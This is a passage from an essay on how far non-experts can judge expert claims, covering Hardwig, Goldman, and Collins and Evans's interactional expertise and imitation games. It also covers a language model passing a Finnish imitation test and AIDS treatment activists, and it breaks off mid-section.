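# How far non-experts can assess expert claims by conversation and questioning

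## Judging a claim one lacks the knowledge to check

People often have to decide whether to believe an expert about something they cannot check. A patient hears a diagnosis and must choose whether to have the operation, and a juror hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell. Both are non-experts (philosophers also say "novice" or "layperson"), meaning they cannot use their own knowledge of a field to decide whether a claim in it is true. Philosophers study the problem as part of the theory of testimony, which concerns the beliefs people take from what others tell them. Sociologists of science start with the experts, watching them at work and asking what they know and how they learned it. Most non-experts can at least talk to an expert, or listen while someone else asks the questions, and scholars disagree about how much this helps them judge the expert's claims.

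In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. His companion Critias has proposed that temperance, the virtue they are trying to define, is a knowledge of knowledge: knowing what one knows and what one does not. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists, but argues that a person who had it could tell only that the doctor has knowledge of some kind. To find out whether it is knowledge of medicine, the person would have to judge whether the doctor's words about health and disease are true and his actions right, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can test a doctor, and that craftsmen in general can recognise only others of their own craft.

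This holds only if an examiner has nothing to go on except the subject matter of medicine. But a patient may notice that the doctor's last six patients are all still ill, and a neighbour may remember that the doctor worked in another trade until last spring. Much of the later argument is about how much such evidence is worth.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could never do it, and would not understand the results. He starts by observing that few of anyone's beliefs rest on evidence they hold themselves. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, without having the evidence for either. His account leaves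 the layperson very little to do beyond deferring to the expert. Because the layperson's reasons are about the expert, learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself.

Hardwig gives questioning a small role. He says the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones, because to confirm a suspicion that one's doctor is incompetent, one would generally have to know what doctors know. A layperson may hit on a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating, so in a conversation the expert ends up judging the layperson's objections. He makes an important exception for evidence that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Where experts disagree and the layperson has no way to rank them, he sees no rational method for choosing a side.

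He adds that experts are in much the same position. His example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that their result might require.

In a second paper (1991), Hardwig called this kind of reliance "blind", and it is not obvious what he meant. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, takes him to mean that a person's knowledge may rest on reasons that only other people have. The person could still have chosen those people carefully. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes him to mean that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert at all. Goldman also notes that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification. But Goldman's reading fits poorly with the 1985 paper, where Hardwig says that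 the layperson's belief can be rational and describes asking several physicians about the local cardiologists before picking one. Kappel's reading seems more accurate, at least for the earlier paper.

Goldman's question is narrower than Socrates's. He asks whether novices, "while remaining novices", can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts is more credible. Novices who train in the field no longer face this problem, but Goldman supposes that time, cost or ability prevents them from doing so before they must decide. They need not accept either expert's view outright, as long as they have good grounds for giving one more credence than the other.

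Goldman says novices find it hard to judge an expert's argument because much of it consists of *esoteric* statements, whose truth they cannot assess from personal knowledge, either because they don't know the vocabulary or because they understand the statement but lack the knowledge to check it. Other statements are *exoteric*, meaning that the novice can find out whether they are true, now or later. A mechanic's remark that the carburettor has worn out is esoteric for most drivers, but any driver can check his prediction that the car will stall again before Friday. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when a second expert denies that it does. Goldman accepts all of this from Hardwig, but replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's. He lists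 five possible sources of such reasons, including the experts' track records and the way they argue. He doesn't claim that a novice always has such reasons, or gets them easily.

### The claim and the person

Most discussions of this subject conflate assessing a claim, such as whether a drug is toxic, with assessing whether the person making it would know. An example from Goldman separates the two. A man sits in a parked car with his eyes shut and hears somebody nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and, without looking at the passing cars, sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. He has learned nothing new about the cars, but he should stop believing the descriptions.

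Evidence about a speaker bears only indirectly on whether a claim is true. The listener first infers from some sign that one speaker knows more than the other, and then that the better-informed speaker is more likely to be right. Either step can fail. A listener may hear a charlatan recite a true sentence from a textbook, or a fully qualified physicist make a mistake about physics.

The size of the gap depends partly on what one means by an expert. For Goldman, an expert must possess a substantial body of truths in the field and be able to use them on new questions, so anyone who correctly identifies an expert has already learned something about how likely the claim is to be true. The sociologist Harry Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone whom an expert community has socialised, without reference to truth. On his definition,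 two experts can contradict each other without either being less of an expert, and there are experts in astrology. Collins wants a definition that an observer can apply while the experts still disagree about who is right, though it looks perverse as advice to a patient. A non-expert who has established that someone belongs to a group of experts must still ask whether to trust that group on the question. Collins thinks ordinary members of a society mostly know which group to trust, such as astronomers rather than astrologers for questions about stars. He and his colleague Robert Evans use the term "transmuted expertise" for turning such social knowledge into a technical judgment.

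### Tacit knowledge and the ladder of expertise

Hardwig thought it a mistake for a patient to read a little and then diagnose himself, because the result would be cruder than the doctor's diagnosis. Collins gives a more specific reason why non-experts can't assess a claim directly by reading up on the subject. Most of what experts know, he holds, is *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has written down and which people acquire by spending time with those who have it. Riding a bicycle is an example, since no set of instructions will keep a beginner upright. Much of scientific judgment is also tacit. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that journals contain papers that everyone in the field ignores, though they look just like the papers around them. Physicists learn which ones to ignore by being around other physicists, and an outsider who only reads the journals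 can't tell.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans ranked kinds of knowledge by how much tacit knowledge each requires. The lowest kind, which they call beer-mat knowledge, consists of facts a person can repeat but not use. The example in their table of expertises is the rule for how a bishop moves, since knowing that rule does not make anyone a chess player.

*Popular understanding* is a grasp of what a field's findings mean, such as a person might get from a good popular book on vaccines. It works well enough for settled science but helps little with an ongoing dispute, where the reader would need to know which objections specialists take seriously.

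*Primary source knowledge* comes from reading research papers. A patient who works through the journal articles on her illness may know more facts about it than her family doctor, but still be unable to tell which articles matter. This level of knowledge is risky because it makes people feel more expert than they are.

*Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do, without being able to do the work. For example, an architect who has never laid a tile can discuss tiles with a tiler and recommend the right ones. Outsiders acquire this expertise through long conversation with practitioners, which Collins stresses is slow and hard. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) describe what outsiders gain as an understanding of a practice "as tested in conversation". They argue that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical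 judgments. They have tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge tries to tell a practitioner from a pretender by their answers.

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, and here the example is the tiler.

The large step is from primary source knowledge to interactional expertise, because tacit knowledge of the field begins there. If Collins and Evans are right, a person can acquire interactional expertise through conversation but not through reading. Someone who has acquired it can assess some claims directly, and so is no longer quite a non-expert in the sense used above. Goldman's novices, by stipulation, do not acquire it and have to work with evidence about the experts. Talking with an expert might therefore help a listener assess the claims directly or give her evidence about the expert, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.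 An hour of lucid answers can leave her feeling that she has understood the evidence when she has observed only that the expert is fluent.

A reviewer in *American Scientist* objected that the scheme works when one specialty is clearly responsible for the problem, but much less well when several specialties and intermediaries compete over it. The objection is fair, because someone deciding about a pesticide might need to know whether toxicology, farming or statistics is the relevant field before they can use the scheme.

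### Sensitivity

*Sensitivity*, which means believing sound claims more than unsound ones rather than trusting or doubting all claims alike, is a better measure of how far questioning helps than agreement with the expert or success at catching bad experts. The expert may be wrong, and anyone can catch every bad expert by believing nobody.

Suppose 100 experts make one claim each, and 80 of the claims are sound and 20 are unsound. Three judges who cannot check the claims each say which ones they accept.

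| Judge | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | Correct verdicts | Sensitivity (gap between acceptance rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 | 0 points |
| Doubts everyone | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 | 0 points |
| Asks questions first | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 75 | 50 points |

A judge who doubts every claim never accepts an unsound one, but her verdicts give no information about which claims are sound. If 80 of 100 claims are sound, a claim she doubts still has an 80% chance of being sound, and she could have reached all hundred verdicts without meeting any expert. The same is true of a milder sceptic who hears that scientists are sometimes careless and lowers his confidence in every claim from 80% to 50%. Grundmann similarly argues in *Experts* that a person who avoids error by suspending judgment on practically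 everything is not thereby an expert.

Suppose a non-expert questions experts about 100 claims, 80 of them sound, and correctly judges 75% of the sound claims and 75% of the unsound ones. She accepts 65 claims, of which 60 (about 92%) are sound, and rejects 35, of which 20 (about 57%) are sound. She has learned something from her questions, but even the claims she rejects are more likely sound than not, so she would do better to hold them with less confidence than to throw them out. She also gets fewer verdicts right than a judge who trusts every claim (75 against 80), but only because so many of the claims are sound. If half were unsound, the trusting judge would get 50 right and she would still get 75.

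Sensitivity leaves out how much harm each mistake does. If one bad drug would do more harm than eighty good ones could make up for, rejecting them all may be prudent. But that would follow from the stakes, and would not show whether the judge could tell a good drug from a bad one.

Hardwig's remark about quacks can also be stated more precisely. Suppose each of the 20 unsound claims comes from a different quack, and questioning exposes the two most obvious quacks without casting doubt on anyone else. Acceptance is then 100% for sound claims and 90% for unsound ones, a sensitivity of 10 points. Hardwig's position is roughly that sensitivity will be low, and Goldman's is that it need not be zero. These positions hardly contradict each other, and they differ mostly over how large sensitivity is under given conditions.

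The conditions for questioning experts vary widely. Collins has spent more than 40 years in contact with gravitational-wave physicists, while a juror may have a few days with an expert witness, and a head of state reading about a drug may never meet the people who studied it. Who asks the questions probably matters too, since a patient has to think of her own while a juror mostly listens to questions that lawyers have prepared. If a rival expert is present, Hardwig's worry about objections is somewhat less serious, because the rival can say whether an objection is a good one, although the listener then has to decide which expert to believe. Sometimes the questioner can check an answer because she already knows it or will learn it within days.

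## A sociologist among gravitational-wave physicists

Few non-experts have questioned specialists for as long as the sociologist Harry Collins did. He studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space that travel outwards from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. In 1972, when Collins was a PhD student, physicists were arguing about whether the American physicist Joseph Weber had detected these waves with large metal bars. Collins (2017), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls visiting laboratories for eight interviews that year, then doing 14 more in 1975 and 1976. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to almost every conference and workshop they held. He talked physics with them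 over coffee, lunch and dinner. By the late 1990s he was having technical conversations like those they had with one another, although he still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector.

*A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) summarises how Collins and Evans think such learning goes. The outsider moves from interview questions to discussion and only later to fluent conversation. At some point the experts begin to take his criticisms seriously. Eventually they become curious about what he knows, because he has been talking to others in the field and can pass on what those others are thinking and doing.

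### Language without practice

The theory of interactional expertise rests on Collins and Evans's "separation principle". A community's language depends on what its members do, so nobody would talk about tennis if nobody played it. But an individual can come to understand the game by talking to players, without holding a racket. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) made the same point about bodies. A language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but an individual can learn it without having such a body. The principle covers only understanding, because talking to players doesn't teach anyone to play.

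One reason to accept the principle is the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. She had been severely disabled from birth, yet Sacks reported that she spoke with complete fluency about a world she had hardly acted in. Collins and Evans think she must have learned about most of it from conversation.

A second reason is that scientists divide up their work. The people who design a detector's mirror suspensions do not analyse its data, but they have to coordinate with the people who do. Collins points out that a newcomer to the field learns one or two of its many practical specialties and picks up the rest through talk, so an outsider who learns none of them is not much worse off. He also watched committees make technical decisions, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation. In these meetings the members discussed the results of experiments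 and calculations that others had done, and did none themselves.

The argument from the division of labour is weaker than it looks, because every specialist in those meetings had done some physics, and that experience may explain why they could follow neighbouring specialties. Madeleine is a better example because she lacked so much of the practice, but Collins and Evans concede that Sacks's account of her is not reliable on this point, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

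Collins and Evans go on from the separation principle to a bolder claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, which holds that a person with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone could tell them from a practitioner. They offer it as a conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, a bold statement that researchers should try to refute, and they admit that refuting it is hard. A critic who cites a failed test must show that the person had every opportunity to learn the language, while a defender who cites a passed test must show that the person learned it from talk alone. Collins and Evans also now think the hypothesis needs some modification for congenital conditions that affect early brain development.

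### The argument with Barry Barish

In 2000 Collins got into a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers. LIGO's instruments, called interferometers, send light down two long arms at right angles and compare the beams that come back. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly. Noise is anything else that disturbs the measurement, and it can hide the wave.

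LIGO's arms were to be 4 kilometres long, and the project had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the team did not yet understand noise well enough to be confident in building the large machines, which cost about $100 million. Collins argued Spero's case to Barish. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript with Collins's notes.

Barish had a simple reply. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so it moves the end of a 4-kilometre arm 100 times as far as the end of a 40-metre one. The team had already reduced the noise in the prototype to the level that LIGO needed. If they could do as well in the large machine, the extra length would supply the missing factor of 100, and Barish regarded that as engineering. He allowed that some unknown source might add a factor of two to the noise, but nothing like a factor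 of 20. (The transcript gives 10⁻¹⁹ metres for the prototype and 10⁻²¹ for LIGO. Physicists normally quote the second figure as a fraction of the arm's length, and the transcript runs the two measures together.)

Collins thought this argument looked decisive. In his notes he asks the reader what he should say next, and adds that a reader who can't think of a good reply has less interactional expertise than he does, however clear the explanation seemed.

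He asked Barish what configuration the prototype had been running in, and whether it had used power recycling. Power recycling gets more light into the arms by using a mirror to send back light that would otherwise return towards the laser. Barish said the prototype had not used it.

Collins asked why LIGO would need power recycling if all it needed was extra length. Barish explained that the large machine needed more light to reach the shot-noise limit. Shot noise comes from random variation in the number of photons arriving at the detector, and it matters less when there are more photons. Barish thus granted that LIGO would differ from the prototype in more than size.

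Collins then asked if some noise might depend on the configuration, and Barish said "Of course". Collins asked whether power recycling could therefore bring in kinds of noise missing from the curve Barish was showing him. Barish agreed that it could, but said that this would be *technical* noise, which depends on how well the team bounces the light around or makes it resonate. He said that technical noise was boring and took hard work, that the people on the prototype hadn't been very good at dealing with it, and that *fundamental* noise was a different matter. When Collins objected that Robbie Vogt, LIGO's previous director, had seen unexpected noise appear every time the configuration changed, Barish said that this was technical too.

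Barish started by saying that no unknown source of noise would keep LIGO from its target, but after a few questions from Collins he said this only of fundamental noise. A reader who knows no physics can see that the claim narrowed, but could hardly have asked the questions that narrowed it, because they depended on knowing that LIGO would use power recycling and that the prototype might not have used it. Collins had also talked to the dissenters, and much of his case came from them.

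Collins could not find out by questioning how bad the technical noise would be, or whether hard work would get rid of it. It also remained unclear whether Barish had a definition of "technical" that did not depend on his expecting to fix the problem. If a physicist can call any new source of noise technical once it turns up, no discovery can count against his claim to understand fundamental noise. Collins could have asked what sort of noise would change Barish's mind, but he would still have needed a physicist to judge whether the answer was reasonable.

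Collins did not think doing fairly well in the argument entitled him to technical input. In a passage from his book *Gravity's Shadow* that Collins and Evans quote, he says he was not really contradicting Barish, because nothing depended on what he thought. Barish had to act on his own judgment and take responsibility for it. Collins imagined one possible exception, in which gravitational radiation caused cancer in people living near power lines. Outsiders with interactional expertise might then reasonably have more influence, since they could draw attention to uncertainties the physicists had already discounted in order to get on with their work.

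LIGO made its first detection in September 2015 with a later generation of instruments, Advanced LIGO. The detection therefore does not show which side was right about noise in the machines Barish was defending.

### Imitation games

Doing well in an argument is weak evidence of understanding, since the other person may simply be polite. In the mid-2000s Collins tried a stricter test, in which a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that one set of answers came from Collins, then read both sets without names and tried to identify his. By Collins's account, seven said they could not tell and two chose Collins as the physicist.

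*Nature* reported this under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists later articles with titles such as "Faking the physics". However, only two of the nine judges were fooled, and the other seven were undecided. Collins also denies that the test was a hoax, since he intended it to demonstrate genuine understanding.

None of the nine judges correctly identified the sociologist, which is impressive, but they all read the same seven pairs of answers, so this was only one test of one sociologist against one physicist. The rules also helped him. Collins and Evans report that they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD. They edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Still, the test was not trivially easy. Plaisance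 and Kennedy note that Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years with the physicists, took it and failed.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) describes the games that Collins, Evans and two colleagues ran before Collins's own test. They began with groups whose members had been in one kind of conversation all their lives. Colour-blind people grow up among people who talk about colour all the time, so they should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal colour vision rarely hear colour-blind people describe how they see the world, so they should do badly in the opposite role. The researchers also tested people with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. These people live mostly among others who lack it, so pretending to lack it should be easier for them than pretending to have it is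 for others.

The results fitted this pattern. Judges could not distinguish genuine members of a group from pretenders who had long been part of its conversation, but they could identify pretenders who had not. The one-line summary in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), that people can't tell a colour-blind person from a sighted one by talking about colour, covers only the first result. The second matters just as much, because it shows that not everyone can pass as a member.

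Experiments with blind people were a harder test of the strong interactional hypothesis, and Collins and Evans began them to find where it failed. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. In an example from *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016), a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind pretender replied that players usually stand at the wrong angle to tell, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood rather than being blind from birth, and the judges were told to ask only about adult life.

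Researchers outside Collins's group have found something similar. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The modified imitation game*, asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once as if they belonged to the other group. Other participants then judged which descriptions were genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and sighted specialists in orientation and mobility. The researchers concluded that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by spending time immersed in the group.

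These experiments support the idea that long exposure to talk produces fluency, but they don't show how much a person can learn in an afternoon.

### Eight questions and five sets of markers

In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test, which comes closer to the position of a non-expert listening to experts. B. S. Sathyprakash, a physicist at Cardiff University, wrote eight new questions. One asked whether a single detector could establish where in the sky a continuous signal came from, and another asked what one should conclude if five years of observation found nothing. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers read all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 (the writer does not know gravitational-wave physics) to 4 (the writer knows it),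 so totals could range from 8 to 32.

The figures below are from Collins, who reported the last row separately because he recruited those markers later. The final column is the gravitational-wave physicists' score minus the social scientists' score.

| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists (3) | Collins (1) | Other physicists (3) | Social scientists (2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
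| Gravitational-wave physicists (4) | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| Ordinary social scientists (2) | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 0 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work (2) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Physicists from another university (2) | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 4 |

The first row mattered to Collins because it shows that physicists in the field rated him nearly as highly as they rated their colleagues. The second row matters most for lay judges. The ordinary social scientists read the same answers and gave practising gravitational-wave physicists exactly the same score as social scientists who were trying to sound like physicists, so their ability to tell experts from non-experts was about zero.

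These markers seem to have had no idea whom to believe and to have put everyone near the middle. A score of 19 averages about 2.4 per answer, closer to "unconvincing" than to "understands", so the real experts did not convince them either. Collins reads the result slightly differently, as a sign that the public is very easy to fool.

The samples are tiny. Nine people answered the questions, no row has more than four markers, and two social scientists cannot represent the public. The markers also could not ask questions, unlike a patient who can tell a doctor she did not follow or a lawyer who can press a witness. The second row is therefore better evidence about reading experts' answers than about questioning them.

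The other rows show that a little background may help, though not reliably. The two social scientists who knew Collins's work separated the groups quite well, perhaps because they had learned something about the field from him or knew how imitation games work. General training in physics helped less. One of the two outside physicists gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, and the other gave marks that Collins calls close to random. The astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked in the same department as the specialists, scored only two points more than the social scientists when specialists marked them. The one who did best said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for reviews and committees, and semi-popular articles.

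### How the expertise faded

By the time of this test, Collins attended at most about one meeting a year. He marked the physicists lower than they marked one another, and when he looked into why, he found that in a couple of cases he had not understood their answers.

One question was why engineers would put a future detector, the Einstein Telescope, underground. Part of the answer is gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors as nearby matter moves. Collins thought the main cause was wind, which changes the density of the air above the detector, and that a shallow tunnel would solve the problem. He marked the physicists down for giving a different answer, but after many inquiries he discovered that he was ten years out of date. Physicists had since found that the effect of air was small and that the serious disturbance came from tiny seismic ripples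 in the earth's surface, which can be avoided only by building much deeper.

Collins thought "the physicists were all wrong and I was right". His old answer had once been correct, and he could still explain it fluently. A non-expert who learned the subject from him in 2015 would have learned the mistake, and nothing in the way he talked would have revealed it.

He reckons that a few emails or telephone calls would repair technical losses like this one. He worries more about no longer knowing the people, which he says takes years to put right. When news of the first detection spread by email in September 2015, he looked at 104 messages from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of the senders. He guesses that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing the writer, he often could not tell how seriously to take an argument. The same kind of knowledge had led physicists to ignore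 a paper of Weber's in 1996.

### Objections

In Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a physicist reviewing *Rethinking Expertise* suggests that asking for the solution to a mathematical problem would be a much easier way to spot the sociologist. Collins and Evans had defended their ban on such questions by saying that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

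Because of the ban, passing the game shows only that someone can discuss the conclusions of calculations, and Collins never claimed that he could check one. Being able to discuss conclusions may be enough to follow Barish's factor of 100, but not to find an error in the noise curve he was pointing to. According to Collins and Evans, Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, disagreed with the physicists, got into another heated argument, and later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. The reviewer thought that a physicist from a different field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The astronomers' poor marks in 2015 are slight evidence against this, but the questions in that test mostly asked for explanations, and a referee may need to check the calculations.

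The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger object that Collins underrates the body. Dreyfus thinks people become experts through bodily practice, whereas Collins thinks they do so by joining a community. Dreyfus and Selinger point out that even Madeleine had a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that experience to understand what others told her. Collins and Evans now accept, at least for the sake of argument, that she had much more to build on than they had assumed. But they ask where her understanding of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation. This reply seems fair, because people may need some kind of body to learn a language, but that would not prevent a sociologist with an ordinary body from learning about lasers by talking.

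Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima make a more practical version of the objection. They say that nobody has produced an example of interactional expertise that came from talk alone. Collins visited laboratories and saw detectors, so besides conversation he had what they call *physical contiguity* with the practice. When Ribeiro studied how trainees learn industrial work, the trainees said that site visits had helped them.

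Collins and Evans answer that seeing a practice may speed up learning without being necessary for it, and they cite the blind participants, who could not have seen a tennis match as adults. They also doubt that Collins learned much physics by looking. A visitor to a detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes in yellow insulation and a control room full of screens, many of which Collins could not read.

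Only one visit clearly taught Collins some physics. It was to TAMA, a smaller interferometer in Tokyo, where many physicists thought that light scattering off the inside of the beam tube was causing unexplained noise. His host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the scattering explanation. This convinced Sanders, although he hadn't touched the tube and Collins can't remember whether he himself had shaken it.

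The story doesn't quite answer Ribeiro and Lima. Sanders managed a project that built such instruments, and that experience may have let him see at once why the shaking mattered. The story shows that a report can replace one particular experience for someone who has had many similar ones. Whether talk can replace all of them is still open, and the experiment with the blind is the best evidence that it can.

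Ribeiro and Lima also argue that imitation games measure the judges as much as the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly imagine colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can ask about this to catch pretenders. Judges with normal colour vision have no such trick. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge affects the result, but say that colour-blind judges know about this mistake only because they have talked to people who make it, which is itself interactional expertise. They add that a pretender must still give plausible answers to pass. Ribeiro and Lima's point is still important, since a pretender may pass either because he understands a great deal or because the judge didn't know what to ask.

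Mads Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), finds the concept inconsistent and vague. He distinguishes passing the game from talking usefully with specialists, and sees no reason in principle why someone could not learn to do the second at a basic level from written sources alone. If he is right, a diligent reader could get further than Collins and Evans allow. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (2015), defend Collins and Evans by separating three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, and the second is bodily skill. They grant that a student could pick up both without full immersion among experts. The third belongs to the group, such as the knowledge of which problems and papers matter, and they argue that a person can get it only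 by joining in. Evans's failure fits their view, but he is only one person.

Plaisance and Kennedy worry about nearly the opposite, that the test excludes too many people. Someone might understand a science and talk productively with its practitioners but still fail because they phrase things unusually or openly disagree with conventional wisdom. Plaisance and Kennedy suspect that the AIDS activists who changed how scientists ran drug trials would have failed. They value such outsiders for what they can say that experts would not, so they find it strange to require them to sound exactly like experts. Selinger and John Mix made a related point in 2004. They also complained, in *On interactional expertise*, that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level.

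Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement. They propose that people who claim interactional expertise should ask themselves whether they could pass under ideal conditions, which questions they would fail, and whether those gaps matter for what they want to say. People who make the claim should also say how long they have spent talking with the specialists. Collins and Evans resist a looser definition because people often believe they understand a science when they don't. Their example is parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. Plaisance and Kennedy are probably right about who deserves a hearing, but the stricter standard is more useful to a non-expert who wants to know whether to trust her own grasp of a subject.

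### A language model passes in Finnish

Until recently the pretenders who passed these games were people who had spent years talking with the group, but a language model has now passed a related test in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question two hidden respondents in Finnish, another participant and the model ChatGPT 5.2, and decide which was human. The researchers expected the model to fail, because it had much less Finnish than English text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They described the experiment to the model and let it write its own prompt.

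At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was that the judges' results should not differ significantly from chance. The judges plainly did not find the model easy to spot, but with only 36 games, the test could well have missed a modest ability to do so.

Half of the judges began by assessing the language, which turned out to be the worst method. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Judges who asked about memories, feelings and tastes did somewhat better, as did those who probed for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier games between humans, language had been the most reliable clue, because human pretenders tend to get a group's way of speaking slightly wrong.

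The judges were looking for an ordinary Finn and asked about everyday life, so none of this shows that the model could have passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. In a 2025 test that the same paper cites, a model used rock climbers' slang and got facts about climbing right, but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

Still, the result weakens an inference that Collins's own case depends on. When he talks fluently about shot noise, a listener can infer that he has spent years among physicists and so has probably understood a good deal. A listener can't infer this about a model that became fluent by training on text. Perhaps text can teach far more than Collins and Evans supposed, or perhaps a speaker can be fluent without the understanding they had in mind. Segersven and Henttonen lean towards the first view, at least in saying that the charge of mere mimicry underrates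 how much competence fluent conversation takes. Their experiment cannot settle the question, because the judges' mistaken beliefs about what models can write helped the model to pass.

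## AIDS activists, Cumbrian sheep farmers and the dispute among sociologists

The Americans who began questioning AIDS researchers in the late 1980s had much less time to learn the science than Harry Collins, who could take decades over gravitational waves because nothing in his own life depended on them. Many of the Americans had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and doctors had no cure. The sociologist Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes how they got researchers to listen, and his book *Impure Science* (1996) gives a longer account.

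Most of these "treatment activists" belonged to committees of the protest group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) or to Project Inform, a San Francisco organisation that taught patients about drugs. They wanted to change how researchers ran clinical trials. In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug being tested or, for comparison, a different treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). A written plan, called a protocol, sets out who may join the trial and what else they may take.

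The AIDS activists learned the science in a way that one of them called "ass backwards". They started with the protocol for a trial that researchers had asked patients to join, then read about how the drug was supposed to work, the biology of the virus, and finally how companies and government agencies test drugs. They also went to scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic doctors and scientists. Mark Harrington was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP in New York. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for the other members. At Brenda Lein's first meeting in San Francisco, someone handed her a stack of papers about a foot high on a single substance. She understood none of it at first, but after about ten readings she decided that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own lingo.

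The best evidence that the activists learned something comes from the researchers. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to a trials committee was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became a sophisticated contributor. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute that ran the trials, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were brilliant, "even more so than some of the scientists". Both men had reason to stay on good terms with the activists, but their remarks don't sound like flattery.

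The activists also had advantages that most patients lack. Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and their gay communities included many doctors and scientists who could explain things to them.

### What the activists asked

In 1988 ACT UP members wrote that it was unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. Researchers can avoid placebos by giving everyone the drug and comparing them with records of earlier patients. But doctors were getting better at diagnosing and managing AIDS, so new patients might live longer than earlier ones even if the drug did nothing. Jim Eigo of ACT UP, who had originally thought placebos were never needed, said in 1991 that they were useful in some short trials that could quickly answer an important question. By the mid-1990s, according to Epstein, nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos for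 conditions that had no effective treatment.

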